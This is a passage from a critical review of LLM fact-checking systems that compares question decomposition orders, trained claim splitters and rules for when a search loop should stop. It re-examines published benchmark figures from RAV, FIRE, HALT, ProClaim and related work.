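Good questions can also improve the search for evidence. Chen and colleagues used a text-matching model to pick out the relevant paragraphs of a PolitiFact article. Its F1 score was 36.9 when it searched with the claim, 44.7 with questions from T5 and 59.6 with questions from annotators. With a plain keyword search, the T5 questions did slightly worse than the claim (36.2 against 39.2).

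A few irrelevant questions can greatly reduce accuracy if a fixed rule decides the verdict. Chen and colleagues estimated each claim's rating from the share of "yes" answers, using questions and answers from annotators, and got a macro-F1 of 0.30 on the six-point scale. After one of them removed the questions that had no bearing on the claim, about one for every three claims, the score rose to 0.46. Unlike a rule that counts answers, a verdict agent that reads them can ignore the irrelevant ones.

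### All at once or one at a time?

A system that writes all its questions together can answer them in parallel, which is faster. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, notes that the questions must not depend on one another, or later ones may turn out to be unanswerable. For example, "Where was the director of *Interstellar* born?" depends on an earlier answer, the director's name, while the two literal questions about the Tesla post can be answered separately.

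Shukla and colleagues compared the two orders in RAV. In the all-at-once version, one call writes every question, a second answers them all and a third returns the verdict. They tested all four combinations of order and question types on two 2024 models. The scores are macro-F1, and the last column is the full RAV design.

| Dataset and model | Verification only, all at once | Verification only, one at a time | Both types, all at once | Both types, one at a time |
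|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-RAW, phi-4 | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.328 | 0.293 |
| LIAR-RAW, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.321 | 0.249 | 0.363 | 0.254 |
| RAWFC, phi-4 | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.639 | 0.675 |
| RAWFC, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.681 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.592 |
| FEVEROUS, phi-4 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| FEVEROUS, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.877 | 0.906 |
| HoVer, phi-4 | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
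| HoVer, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.684 | 0.723 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.618 | 0.647 | 0.635 |

According to the paper's text, the full design beats the other three versions by averages of 5.43%, 11.82% and 1.69%, in the order of the columns, but these figures don't match the scores. Plain averages of the scores put the full design 1.6% and 2.7% ahead of the two versions with only verification questions, but 1.9% behind the version that writes both types of question all at once.

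The results differed clearly between datasets, which the average doesn't show. On FEVEROUS and HoVer, asking one question at a time did better in all eight comparisons, by up to 0.05. On LIAR-RAW, asking all the questions at once did better in all four, by up to 0.11. On RAWFC, asking one at a time raised phi-4's scores by 0.02 to 0.04 but lowered Llama's by 0.09 to 0.13.

The gains on the Wikipedia datasets are expected, since many of those claims are chains in which one answer supplies the name for the next question. The losses on LIAR-RAW and RAWFC are harder to interpret because the versions differ in more than order. Shukla and colleagues ran each all-at-once version three times per claim and took the majority label, but they mention no such vote for the others. Voting probably helps most where the verdict is least stable, as on a five-point political scale. The answer agent in the all-at-once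 version also sees all the questions together, which gives it a better idea of the claim. Either difference could explain part of the all-at-once advantage on those two datasets. The gains on FEVEROUS and HoVer are more convincing because they appeared despite the vote.

A second comparison comes from *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024), which describes team Papelo's entry in the 2024 AVeriTeC contest. The system writes a question, searches Google, chooses the best result and answers from it. GPT-4o then either judges the claim true or false, or writes another question, up to five in total. If GPT-4o reaches a verdict before the fifth question, the system fills the remaining places with paraphrases of earlier questions and answers those too.

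Malon used 200 development claims to test several ways of writing the questions. The *AVeriTeC score* is the share of claims for which the label is right and the question-answer pairs overlap enough in wording with the annotators' pairs.

| Who writes the first question | Who writes the later ones | Label accuracy | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as part of one list | GPT-4o, in the same list | 70.5% | 0.340 |
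| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, after each answer | 72.0% | 0.385 |
| T5 | T5, after each answer | 71.5% | 0.370 |
| T5 | GPT-4o, after each answer | 75.0% | 0.495 |

Malon attributes the whole difference between the first and last rows, 4.5 points of accuracy and 0.155 of AVeriTeC score, to follow-up questions. But only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of question order. Their accuracy differs by 1.5 points, or three claims out of 200, which could easily be chance. Their AVeriTeC scores differ by 0.045, or nine claims.

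The rest of the gain came from having T5 write the first question. Malon had trained it on AVeriTeC's own questions, and annotators usually opened by rephrasing the claim. T5 learned to do the same, while GPT-4o often wrote something more complicated. The AVeriTeC score rewards questions that resemble the annotators', so T5's question can raise the score even if the verdict doesn't change. Accuracy and the score can differ widely. Without the paraphrases, accuracy was still 74.5% but the score fell to 0.225. However, T5's opening question also led to the right label for six more claims, so a plain restatement of the claim may make a better first search too.

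InFact, which won the same contest with a score of 0.63 according to Liu and colleagues, plans ten questions in advance. Malon's system scored 0.477, but its label accuracy on the development set was higher, at 75.4% compared with 72.4% for InFact. The two systems also searched different sources, and Malon's could return only "supported" or "refuted", so we can't tell from the contest which order of asking questions is better.

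Whether further rounds of questions help may depend on how good the first round is. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) studies a related task, matching facts in a text to entries in a taxonomy. It reports that repeated searching beat a weak single pass but did not help after a strong first round of parallel searches. The share of correct entries among the top 50 results stayed about the same (0.550 after the first round, 0.544 after the last), and the final accuracy was 0.226, compared with 0.255 for the purely parallel version.

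### Questions arranged as a graph

A system can also combine the two orders. Rolinger and Liu (2025), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, describe an entry for the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, which required open models and a running time of under a minute per claim. They used Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, and trained it separately for writing questions, answering them and choosing a verdict. The system works in four steps:

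1. Write several questions about the claim, discard near-duplicates and start a branch from each of the rest.
2. In each branch, answer the question from several documents separately and merge the answers, so that one unreliable document has less influence.
3. Choose a verdict for the branch. If the answers don't settle the claim, write a follow-up question that takes them into account and return to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.
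4. Take the majority verdict of the branches.

The system scored 0.366 on the development claims and 0.244 on the test claims, compared with 0.296 and 0.202 for the organisers' baseline, and took less than 20 seconds per claim. These scores aren't comparable with Malon's, because the 2025 contest used a language model instead of word overlap to compare evidence. Rolinger and Liu did not test a version with a single chain of questions, so it's unclear whether the graph caused the gain over the baseline. They also found that the system had learned from the annotators to start by rephrasing the claim, which often led to short, shallow sequences of questions.

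### Do the questions match those of human annotators?

Shukla and colleagues tested RAV's question agent and answer agent separately on 500 AVeriTeC claims, giving neither agent any evidence. They used a language model to compare RAV's questions with the annotators'. *Coverage*, the extent to which RAV's questions included the annotators' questions, was 37.6%. *Relevance*, the extent to which RAV's questions bore on the claim, was 82.6%. When given all 1,287 of the annotators' questions, the answer agent answered 42.0% correctly from memory.

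When relevance is high but coverage is low, the question agent stays on topic but misses most of what the annotators looked into. This failure is hard to see. If the record for the gun-deaths claim contains only the question of whether the United States has the highest number, with the answer yes, the question and answer both look fine. Nothing in the record shows that a question about rates is missing, and the verdict agent sees only the record and the claim. A reader can use the record to catch a wrong answer, but needs some knowledge of the subject to notice a missing question. The failure matters most for half-true claims, whose label often depends on context that the speaker left out.

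The 37.6% figure may make the question agent look worse than it is. Without evidence, RAV had to base each new question on answers from memory, and more than half of such answers were probably wrong. The annotators could search the web as they wrote. Liu and colleagues also point out that the annotators' questions are only one of many reasonable sets. Even in ClaimDecomp, where pairs of annotators had read the same fact-checker's paragraph, 18% of one annotator's questions had no counterpart in the other's set.

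Liu and colleagues' system, built on Llama-3-70B from 2024, generated three deliberately different sets of questions per claim instead of one, or about 7.5 questions instead of 2.3. This raised the overlap with the annotators' questions from 0.28 to 0.40. However, the measure does not penalise superfluous questions, so adding more cannot lower the score.

Coverage is much higher when questions are checked against the claim itself. Roy Dipta and Ferraro found that 87% to 89% of the parts of claims taken from Wikipedia had a matching question. Their question writer could read the evidence, and every part was something the claim states. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models are good at literal questions and that most of the questions they miss are implied ones.

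The relevance figure probably makes RAV look better than it is. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) asked a language model to rate how relevant each question was to its claim. It gave nearly every question about 0.9, including tangential questions and ones that led to the wrong verdict. They replaced the rating with a *leave-one-out* test, in which a judge model predicts the verdict from all the answers, then again with one answer removed. A question is necessary if the verdict is right only with its answer, redundant if the verdict is right either way, and harmful if the verdict is right only without its answer. Unlike a relevance rating, this test measures what a question contributes to the verdict, but it needs claims with known verdicts and many extra model calls.

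### Training the decomposition step

All the RAV results above come from prompting. Another approach is to train only the model that splits the claim. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. The trained model splits sentences from chatbot answers into short statements, or *subclaims*, instead of questions. A separate 7-billion-parameter verifier checks each subclaim against retrieved evidence. A sentence counts as supported only if all its subclaims are.

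The training had two stages. First, the model learned from about 13,700 examples written by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model. Each example shows four steps: find the part of the sentence that can be checked, replace pronouns and vague references, note relations such as cause or time, and write the subclaims. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same sentence and training favours those with above-average rewards. The reward is the sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

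- **Format:** whether the output has the right structure.
- **Verifier:** 1 − (p − ℓ)², where ℓ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and p is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the subclaims are true.
- **Checklist:** a larger model's ratings of each subclaim, for instance on whether it is a single checkable statement and adds nothing to the original.

The verifier part can discourage splitting. Suppose the model splits a true sentence into two subclaims, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The geometric mean is 0.6, so the reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If the model had left the sentence whole and the verifier had given it 0.9, the reward would have been 0.99. When Magomere and colleagues trained with only the format and verifier parts, the model split less. On FELM, a set of chatbot answers from outside the training data, it wrote 3.4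 subclaims per answer instead of 5.1, and macro-F1 fell from 68.6% to 64.9%.

With the full training, the small model reached an average macro-F1 of 71.8% over six test settings, compared with 69.2% for the same model and prompt without training and 71.1% for the 405-billion-parameter model that wrote the examples. The number of subclaims also mattered. A prompt that split answers into 23 subclaims on average scored 65.5%, and some of its subclaims were trivial, such as that a date is a date. DyDecomp, an earlier trained method that produced fewer than two, scored 65.9%. On one set of long answers, DyDecomp recognised only 8% of the unsupported ones, compared with 50% for the new method, which produced about eight subclaims on average across all the settings.

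The gains were uneven. On one set of sentences from the search engine Perplexity, macro-F1 rose from 67.5% without training to 71.6% after the first stage and 73.2% after both. On FELM the fully trained model scored 67.2%, 1.4 points below the untrained one. Still, the trained model did better than the untrained one in five of the six settings where Magomere and colleagues swapped in a different verifier, so training did more than fit it to the verifier used in its reward. They did not test it on multi-hop claims. It writes every subclaim before the search for evidence begins, so it can't use one answer to word the next subclaim. RAV did better on HoVer's multi-hop claims when it could use earlier answers this way.

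## When should the model stop asking?

A system that plans all its questions in advance stops when it has answered them, but one that asks one question at a time needs a rule for ending the loop. If the loop ends too soon, part of the claim goes unchecked. *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2026), a survey of systems that alternate between searching and reasoning, points out that ending too late makes the prompts longer, keeps the user waiting and gives the model more irrelevant text. *Early stopping* means ending the loop before its maximum length, the *step cap*, because the model judges that it has enough to decide. Most systems use both, and they differ mainly in what makes the judgement and what it is based on.

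### Leaving it to the question agent

RAV's question agent must ask at least one question and is prompted to send a stop signal once the answers verify every aspect of the claim. The agent must therefore decide what those aspects are and whether the answers cover them, and no other part of the system checks either judgement.

Shukla and colleagues capped the number of questions at ten after trying caps of 5, 10, 15 and 20 on six datasets. On most of them, macro-F1 levelled off by ten, and higher caps either did not improve it or lowered it. A higher cap can change the verdict only on claims for which the agent is still asking at question ten. Most claims in RAWFC and Politi-Fact-Only took few questions, so raising the cap from 10 to 20 on those datasets is a weak test of whether more questions help. On LIAR-RAW the most common number of questions was ten, which suggests that the cap ended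 many runs before the agent chose to stop.

Shukla and colleagues think these counts suggest that more questions go with better scores. But RAV asked more questions on LIAR-RAW than on Politi-Fact-Only, their two five-label political datasets, and scored lower on LIAR-RAW with both of its best models (0.29 against 0.37 with phi-4, 0.25 against 0.42 with Llama-3.1-70B). Perhaps the agent keeps asking because the evidence doesn't contain the answers, in which case a long run is a sign of poor evidence.

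### What each question costs

On the Wikipedia datasets, the average number of questions rises with claim difficulty. A RAV run that stops after T questions makes 2T + 2 model calls. A run that reaches the question cap makes 21 calls, because it needs no call for the stop signal.

| Type of claim | Questions (average) | Model calls at that length |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim, direct classification | 0 | 1 |
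| HoVer, two hops | 4 | 10 |
| HoVer, three hops | 5 | 12 |
| HoVer, four hops | 6 | 14 |
| FEVEROUS, numerical reasoning | 7 | 16 |
| FEVEROUS, tables combined with text | 8 | 18 |
| Any claim that reaches the cap | 10 | 21 |

On both HoVer and FEVEROUS, the counts form two clusters, one of short runs and one of long runs, so a budget based on the average would be wrong for many claims.

The calls also differ in size. Every answer call includes all the evidence, so in a ten-question run on Politi-Fact-Only the model processes about 7,400 tokens of evidence on average, ten times as many as in direct classification. This count excludes the eight worked examples included in every call to the question agent.

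Running time depends on how many claims the system handles together. In Shukla and colleagues' comparison, RAV was faster than HiSS only from about 150 claims upward. It checked more than 250 claims in less than 110 seconds, or under half a second per claim. A loop of ten or more calls can reach that speed only by processing many claims in parallel, so the comparison measures throughput. A single verdict would take longer, because each question depends on the answer before it. Rolinger and Liu's graph of questions took 15 to 19 seconds per claim on one graphics processor.

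### Answer now or search again

RAV's question agent decides only whether to continue, and a separate agent gives the verdict. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) combines the two decisions in one prompt. The model reads the claim and the evidence so far, then returns either a true-or-false verdict or a search query. After a query, the system adds Google's result snippets to the evidence and runs the prompt again. The first pass has no evidence, so the model can settle a familiar claim from memory without searching. Once the number of searches reaches a cap, a final prompt makes the model choose true or false.

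In FIRE, the model should answer if it is confident and search if it isn't, but FIRE doesn't set a numerical threshold for confidence. The model judges its confidence in the same written reasoning that produces the answer. Xie and colleagues mention a separate confidence estimate as future work.

They tested FIRE on 559 claims from three datasets of chatbot output and compared it with three systems that do not adjust the number of searches to the claim. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap 2024 model. The last column averages macro-F1 over the three datasets.

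| System | Model cost | Search cost | Hours | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | $1.49 | $3.67 | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Factcheck-GPT | $1.28 | uses its own scraper | 4.1 | 0.66 |
| SAFE | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.3 | 0.70 |
| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| FIRE without search | $0.11 | none | 1.3 | 0.67 |

The main savings Xie and colleagues report for FIRE, a 7.6-fold cut in model costs and a 16.5-fold cut in search costs, are relative to the average of three other systems. Compared with SAFE, the cheapest and most accurate of the three, FIRE cuts model costs threefold and search costs about fifteenfold, with practically the same macro-F1. With the larger GPT-4o, both systems have a macro-F1 of 0.76.

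Removing the search tool lowered macro-F1 by only 0.04 with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.01 to 0.02 with GPT-4o, as the last row of the table shows. So little searching was enough because the models already knew about many of the claims, and much of the saving comes from those claims. The saving would probably be smaller on very recent political claims.

Xie and colleagues also tried to force more searching, on 631 claims from a fourth dataset. Requiring at least one search nearly doubled the search cost, from $0.44 to $0.83, without improving F1 on either label. Requiring at least two lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.84 on true claims and from 0.67 to 0.64 on false ones. They conclude that most of these claims are simple and that extra results add noise. However, searches in the "at least two" setting cost only $0.87, which at their price of about $0.001 each pays for some 830 searches, or 1.3 per claim.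 The model apparently did not follow the instruction, so the test is weak evidence of what two searches for every claim would do. HiSS offers some independent evidence that extra searching helps little, since searching for every question raised its F1 by only about one point.

FIRE searched little when it could choose whether to search. At the same price per search, its bills for the 559 claims would cover about one search for every three claims with GPT-4o-mini and about one per claim with GPT-4o.

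### Continuing while the evidence is insufficient

Another rule, for datasets with a "not enough information" label, is to predict a verdict after every round and continue as long as the prediction is that label. Rolinger and Liu's system does this in each branch of its graph. The verdict model has to recognise incomplete evidence, but AVeriTeC contains only finished sequences of questions, so Rolinger and Liu cut the sequences short. A claim with four question-answer pairs yields three extra training examples, containing the first pair, the first two and the first three, each labelled "not enough information". Some of these labels must be wrong, since a single early answer can be enough to refute a claim.

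On the 500 development claims, the system reached an F1 of 0.82 for refuted claims and 0.62 for supported ones. Rolinger and Liu suspect that it refutes a claim when the first round finds no support and fails to notice when it has enough evidence to confirm one. They report finding no consistently reliable test of whether the evidence suffices. A verdict of "not enough information" sends a claim back for more questions, so it can be final only if the rounds run out. The system chose that label for 10 of the 500 claims, and its F1 on the label was 0.

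*DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule with just two rounds to check whether a cited scientific paper supports the sentence that cites it. A model first reads the paper's abstract. If it returns "supports" or "contradicts", the check ends. If it returns "not enough information", the system fetches the full text, picks the two passages closest to the claim and asks the model again. On 91 test claims, the check ended at the abstract for 67%, and accuracy (as micro-F1) was 86.7%, 4.5 points, or about four claims, above the best model that read only abstracts. Full text was available for 81% of the papers, so the second round may not be possible for the others.

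The stopping point depends heavily on which model reads the abstract, because some models commit to a verdict more readily than others. On 565 other claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned "supports" for 34% of the claims that the abstract left open. The older GPT-4 was the most balanced of the models. GPT-5.4's error lowers its accuracy as a one-step classifier, but in a staged system it only leads to an extra lookup. Sonnet's error ends the check with a wrong label that no later stage revisits.

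### A separate judge of the evidence

All the stopping rules so far rely on a model that is also trying to write a question or reach a verdict. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* compares several independent judges inside one system, ProClaim. An agent searches for papers on a scientific claim, such as that one protein activates another, and stores the relevant facts in a file, each marked as supporting, refuting or neutral. The judge scores the claim and file together from 0 to 1, and the agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

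The trained version of the judge is a very small two-layer neural network. Its input is ten numbers, including how closely the papers match the claim, a separate model's estimate of how strongly they support or contradict it, and bibliographic data. The researchers trained it on 279 claims from a different dataset. They then changed only the judge and compared the results on 200 claims, 40 from each of five expert databases. *Agreement* is the share of verdicts that match the database, with an "uncertain" verdict counting as a miss. The figures below are averages across the five databases.

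| What decides when to stop | Agreement | Judge calls per claim |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to use all four rounds | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| A judge that always says "continue" | 0.69 | 2.9 |
| A random stop-or-continue signal | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| The trained judge | 0.77 | 2.7 |

The trained judge beat the fixed rounds by 0.12, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). But a random signal also beat the fixed rounds, so this gap overstates the value of reading the evidence. The trained judge's gain over the random signal was 0.07, or about 15 claims out of 200. It beat Sonnet by about three claims, which could easily be chance, but it is far cheaper to run. The language models stopped sooner than the trained judge on every set, and on the one set examined more closely, they tended to score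 the evidence too high. The number of rounds also varied in the "fixed" condition, because the agent could ignore the prompt and stop early, and often did.

Other judges return more than a score. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a question-answering system, the judge decides whether the retrieved text is sufficient and, if not, lists the missing facts by type, such as a birthplace or an alias. The system uses this list to choose its next search. In *Stop or Clarify?* (2026), a module uses the verifier's probabilities for each label to estimate the risk of stopping and the value of one more focused search, then decides whether to stop or search. It updates its estimates of that value using the claims it has already finished.

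### Ticking off the required facts

An overall score can be high because the evidence for one part of a claim is very good. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) checks each part separately, starting from a list of the facts an answer requires. After each search, a small trained verifier compares every new sentence with every fact on the list and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or neither. The system keeps the best label for each fact and stops when every fact has a match.

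Roh and Han tested this on question answering, not on claims, with two small open models from 2024 (Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters). They used 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets and allowed up to eight searches. The 3-billion-parameter model used up its search budget on 78% to 88% of questions. Given a list of facts taken from the datasets' annotations, HALT cut the number of searches by 37%, 45% and 20%, and the share of exactly correct answers changed by +1.5, −0.9 and +0.3 percentage points. A real system has no such annotations. When a model wrote the list from the question alone, the reductions were only 17%, 18% and 2%, again without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

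The alternatives did worse on the same datasets:

- **One match is enough.** A version that stopped as soon as any fact had a match would have ended after the first search on 77% of the questions in HotpotQA, most of which need two facts.
- **Ask a model whether the evidence suffices.** This saved more searches than the generated list on two datasets, but on HotpotQA it stopped too soon and gave worse answers.
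- **Search only when the model is unsure of its next words.** This method, FLARE, cut searches by more than 70% but lost 6.3 points of accuracy on HotpotQA and 3.2 on MuSiQue.
- **Train a judge of overall sufficiency.** Two such judges almost never stopped the loop, in contrast to ProClaim's.

Checking each fact made HALT process more tokens in total than the loop it shortened. Most of them went through a fast scoring step, though, so the time per HotpotQA question still fell from 47 seconds to 31 with the annotated list and 41 with the generated one.

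In open retrieval from all of Wikipedia, HALT rarely found a match for every fact. It stopped the loop on 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 68% when the right passages were guaranteed to be in the pool. Of the answers to those 6.4% of questions, 39% were correct, compared with 11% overall. Matching every fact is therefore some reason to trust an answer, and failing to do so could be a reason to abstain.

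### Stopping too soon

When a loop stops too soon, its log has no question about part of the claim, as in the George Brown run. Both answers in that log are definite, so it looks complete, and a reader has to compare it with the claim phrase by phrase to notice the gap.

Overconfidence is even harder to detect from the log. When FIRE's model answers from memory, the log contains a verdict and no evidence, whether the memory is right or wrong. Written reasoning seems to encourage answering from memory. On BingCheck, one of FIRE's three test sets, GPT-4o-mini settled most claims without searching when it could write out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most claims when it could not. Its F1 was higher with the reasoning, so its confidence on these claims was mostly justified. Xie and colleagues also read 135 of FIRE's errors by hand and traced 16 to false information in the model's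 memory and 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence, including long claims for which the evidence covered only some of the parts.

HALT's list can counter this error as well as save searches. Roh and Han's 7-billion-parameter model almost always stopped by itself, but 51% to 79% of its questions, depending on the dataset, still had an unmatched fact when it did. They made the model continue on those questions. On the 511 affected HotpotQA questions, the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 32%, slightly above the 31% from continuing to the cap. Over all questions, the gain was 2.7 to 8.2 points with annotated lists and 2.8 to 7.1 with generated ones.

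In fact-checking, a list of this kind can cover what a claim states but may miss what it implies, because the system writes the list before reading any evidence. If the model doesn't think of the implied question about gun-death rates at the start, the loop will stop once every item on the list is complete, without having asked it.

### Stopping too late

Repetition is the clearest sign that a loop should have ended. The BurNIng run, with its two fruitless questions about the same 19 awards, is one example. Another RAV log concerns the claim that Ghassan Muhsen, an Iraqi diplomat and artist, has had about 50 solo and joint shows on four continents. The third question was whether this was true, and the answer was no, 18 solo and over 30 joint shows. The fifth question was almost the same, and the answer was "over 48". The log then contained both a "no" and a total that fits "about 50", and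 the verdict agent returned "refutes".

More questions create more chances for such conflicts. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 34% after four questions and 65% after ten. Repeating a question can correct an earlier mistake, but only if the verdict agent can tell which answer is right.

Simple text comparison catches much of the repetition. Xie and colleagues found that models repeated their search queries even when the prompt told them to look for something new. They had FIRE end the loop when two consecutive queries or results scored above 0.9 on a standard similarity measure. Search costs fell by a third, from $0.44 to $0.29, and F1 did not drop. Adding a prompt that asked for more varied queries made the scores slightly worse. Pavlíček and colleagues also found in controlled tests that further searches rarely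 brought more of the reference evidence to the model that gave the verdict.

Models often keep searching after judging their search results useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave ReAct-style agents a search tool that sometimes returned unrelated paragraphs, and asked them on a separate copy of the conversation whether each result was useful. The agents called the results of a failing tool useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of questions, and otherwise kept searching until they had used all eight actions. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without any prompting. Even so, when it had judged five results in a row useless, it used up its budget on 45% of questions.

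Instructions helped only partly. When the prompt stated the budget, the smaller models answered on their last action, even when the budget doubled from eight to sixteen actions, and the extra actions did not improve accuracy. When the prompt stated the stopping rule, only two of the four open models followed it, and only some of the time. Search-R1, an agent trained through reinforcement learning to search, did no better. Taking the decision away from the model worked. After the model had judged five results useless, the program around it removed every option except answering.

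On 292 FEVER claims, this enforced rule raised the share of correct verdicts by 13 to 20 points. Part of that gain comes from the way the test was scored. The claims had two possible labels in equal numbers, so a forced guess was right half the time, while an agent that ran out of actions without answering scored nothing. The test also did not allow the answer "not enough information", which a fact-checker should usually return after five failed searches in a row.

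## Does the multi-step method beat direct classification?

Shukla and colleagues tested whether RAV's extra model calls lead to more correct verdicts than direct classification. They gave both methods the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, and the same gold evidence. RAV did much better on HoVer and on filtered political claims, about equally well on FEVEROUS, and worse on the other three datasets.

### The same model with and without the loop

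The scores below are macro-F1. In the last column, RAV's answer agent had no evidence and answered from memory.

| Dataset (number of labels) | Direct, gold evidence | RAV, gold evidence | Difference | RAV, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, two hops (2) | 0.648 | 0.768 | +0.120 | 0.647 |
| HoVer, three hops (2) | 0.636 | 0.719 | +0.083 | 0.611 |
| HoVer, four hops (2) | 0.573 | 0.679 | +0.107 | 0.590 |
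| FEVEROUS (2) | 0.900 | 0.906 | +0.007 | 0.629 |
| Politi-Fact-Only (5) | 0.316 | 0.416 | +0.100 | 0.265 |
| Politi-Fact-Only, unfiltered evidence (5) | 0.572 | 0.450 | −0.121 | 0.224 |
| LIAR-RAW (5) | 0.329 | 0.254 | −0.075 | 0.237 |
| RAWFC (3) | 0.783 | 0.592 | −0.191 | 0.495 |

On HoVer, the gain from a question loop does not grow with the length of the chain of facts in a claim, even though the loop should help most with such claims. On FEVEROUS, direct classification already scored 0.90, which left little room for improvement.

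The two Politi-Fact-Only rows differ only in whether the evidence includes the fact-checkers' commentary. Removing it lowered direct classification's score by 45% and RAV's by 8%. A model that reads the whole text in one call can pick up the fact-checker's conclusion, whereas RAV's verdict agent sees only short answers. RAWFC's evidence consists of fact-checkers' explanations, so this probably also explains much of RAV's loss there. The result without commentary is the better guide for claims that nobody has checked yet.

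Leakage is a weaker explanation for the LIAR-RAW result. The evidence there also comes from fact-checkers' explanations, but direct classification scored only 0.329, so it can't have found many conclusions to copy. RAV seems to have made little use of this evidence, since adding it raised the score by only 0.017. The version of RAV that writes all its questions at once scored 0.363, slightly above direct classification, so not every question-based method did worse.

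The last column also gives an idea of how noisy these scores are. Without evidence, RAV's two political scores should be about equal, because the claims are the same, but they differ by 0.041. Shukla and colleagues give two scores for RAV on Politi-Fact-Only, 0.377 and 0.416, which are about as far apart. Differences of this size on the political sets could therefore be chance.

The direct baseline was probably weaker than it needed to be. Shukla and colleagues tried seven prompts and chose one that tells the model to pick a label without explaining its reasoning, whereas RAV's question and verdict prompts ask for reasoning and include worked examples. If the 70-billion-parameter baseline used the chosen prompt, as the paper implies, any difference in results could come from the loop, the reasoning or the examples.

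The version of RAV without written reasoning is a closer match for this baseline. It scored 0.346 on Politi-Fact-Only, only 0.03 above direct classification, and fell below direct classification by 0.025 on FEVEROUS and 0.228 on RAWFC. Much of the gain on political claims may therefore come from reasoning, which a single call could also write out. Shukla and colleagues did not run the version without reasoning on HoVer, and they report no results for a single call with reasoning on any dataset, so it is unknown how much the loop itself contributed to the HoVer gains.

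On HoVer, RAV without evidence scored about as well as direct classification with gold evidence, and slightly better on four-hop claims. Llama probably knew many of the facts from Wikipedia, but a one-step classifier that made good use of the evidence should still have done better than a system without any. Jiang and colleagues' small 2020 classifier, trained on HoVer, did so, labelling 81.2% of claims correctly from gold evidence in one step. The labels are evenly balanced, so that figure is roughly comparable with macro-F1, and it is higher than RAV's score at any number of hops. Some of this classifier's advantage may come from regularities in HoVer's wording, which wouldn't help with other claims.

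Shukla and colleagues also tested three smaller models on Politi-Fact-Only. Compared with direct classification, RAV's macro-F1 was about 0.01 higher with Mistral-7B, 0.06 higher with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 lower with Gemma-2-9B. These comparisons are less well matched, because RAV used the instruction-tuned versions of the models and direct classification apparently used the base versions. Still, they provide no evidence that the larger model's ten-point gain carries over to small ones.

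### Where the 57.5% comes from

Shukla and colleagues' headline result is that RAV beats existing methods by 57.5% on Politi-Fact-Only. This figure averages relative gains of 31.5% over direct classification (from 0.316 to 0.416) and 83.5% over HiSS (from 0.226 to 0.416). HiSS ran on the same Llama model with gold evidence and scored lower than direct classification, so including it raises the average. The 31.5% gain is the relevant figure for choosing between RAV and direct classification.

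Asking questions does not always help. HiSS did worse than a single call on the filtered claims, but on the unfiltered ones it scored 0.605, higher than both RAV and direct classification.

Shukla and colleagues report that RAV beat ProgramFC by about 3% on HoVer, with gains of 1.5%, 5.0% and 1.8% on two-, three- and four-hop claims. But the systems used different models. RAV used Llama-3.1-70B, while ProgramFC used older models, which Shukla and colleagues list as text-davinci-003 and Pan and colleagues describe as Codex and FLAN-T5. The newer model could account for the whole gain. On FEVEROUS, ProgramFC still has the higher score (0.927 against 0.906). RAV beat direct classification with the same model by 13% to 19% on HoVer.

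### Medical claims

*Step-by-Step Fact Verification System for Medical Claims with Explainable Reasoning* (Vladika, Hacajová and Matthes, 2025) adapts QACheck's loop to health claims. The model answers its questions from a web search or from memory and returns "supported" or "refuted".

The comparison system was an older three-part pipeline. It uses the claim as a search query to find documents, selects the passages closest to the claim and passes them to DeBERTa, a small classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The tests covered 327 claims from people's health questions (HealthFC), 264 claims from Twitter (CoVERT) and 693 claims that experts wrote from scientific abstracts (SciFact). Vladika and colleagues left out claims labeled "not enough information".

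Their scores are F1 for a single label, apparently "supported". A system that always answered "supported" would score well, because most of the claims are true. The second column gives that system's score, calculated from the class counts.

| Dataset | Always "supported" | Three-part pipeline, best source | Step by step, GPT-4o-mini, web | Step by step, GPT-4o-mini, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
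| HealthFC | 76.4 | 76.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| CoVERT | 85.7 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| SciFact | 79.4 | 82.7 | 87.6 | 83.0 |

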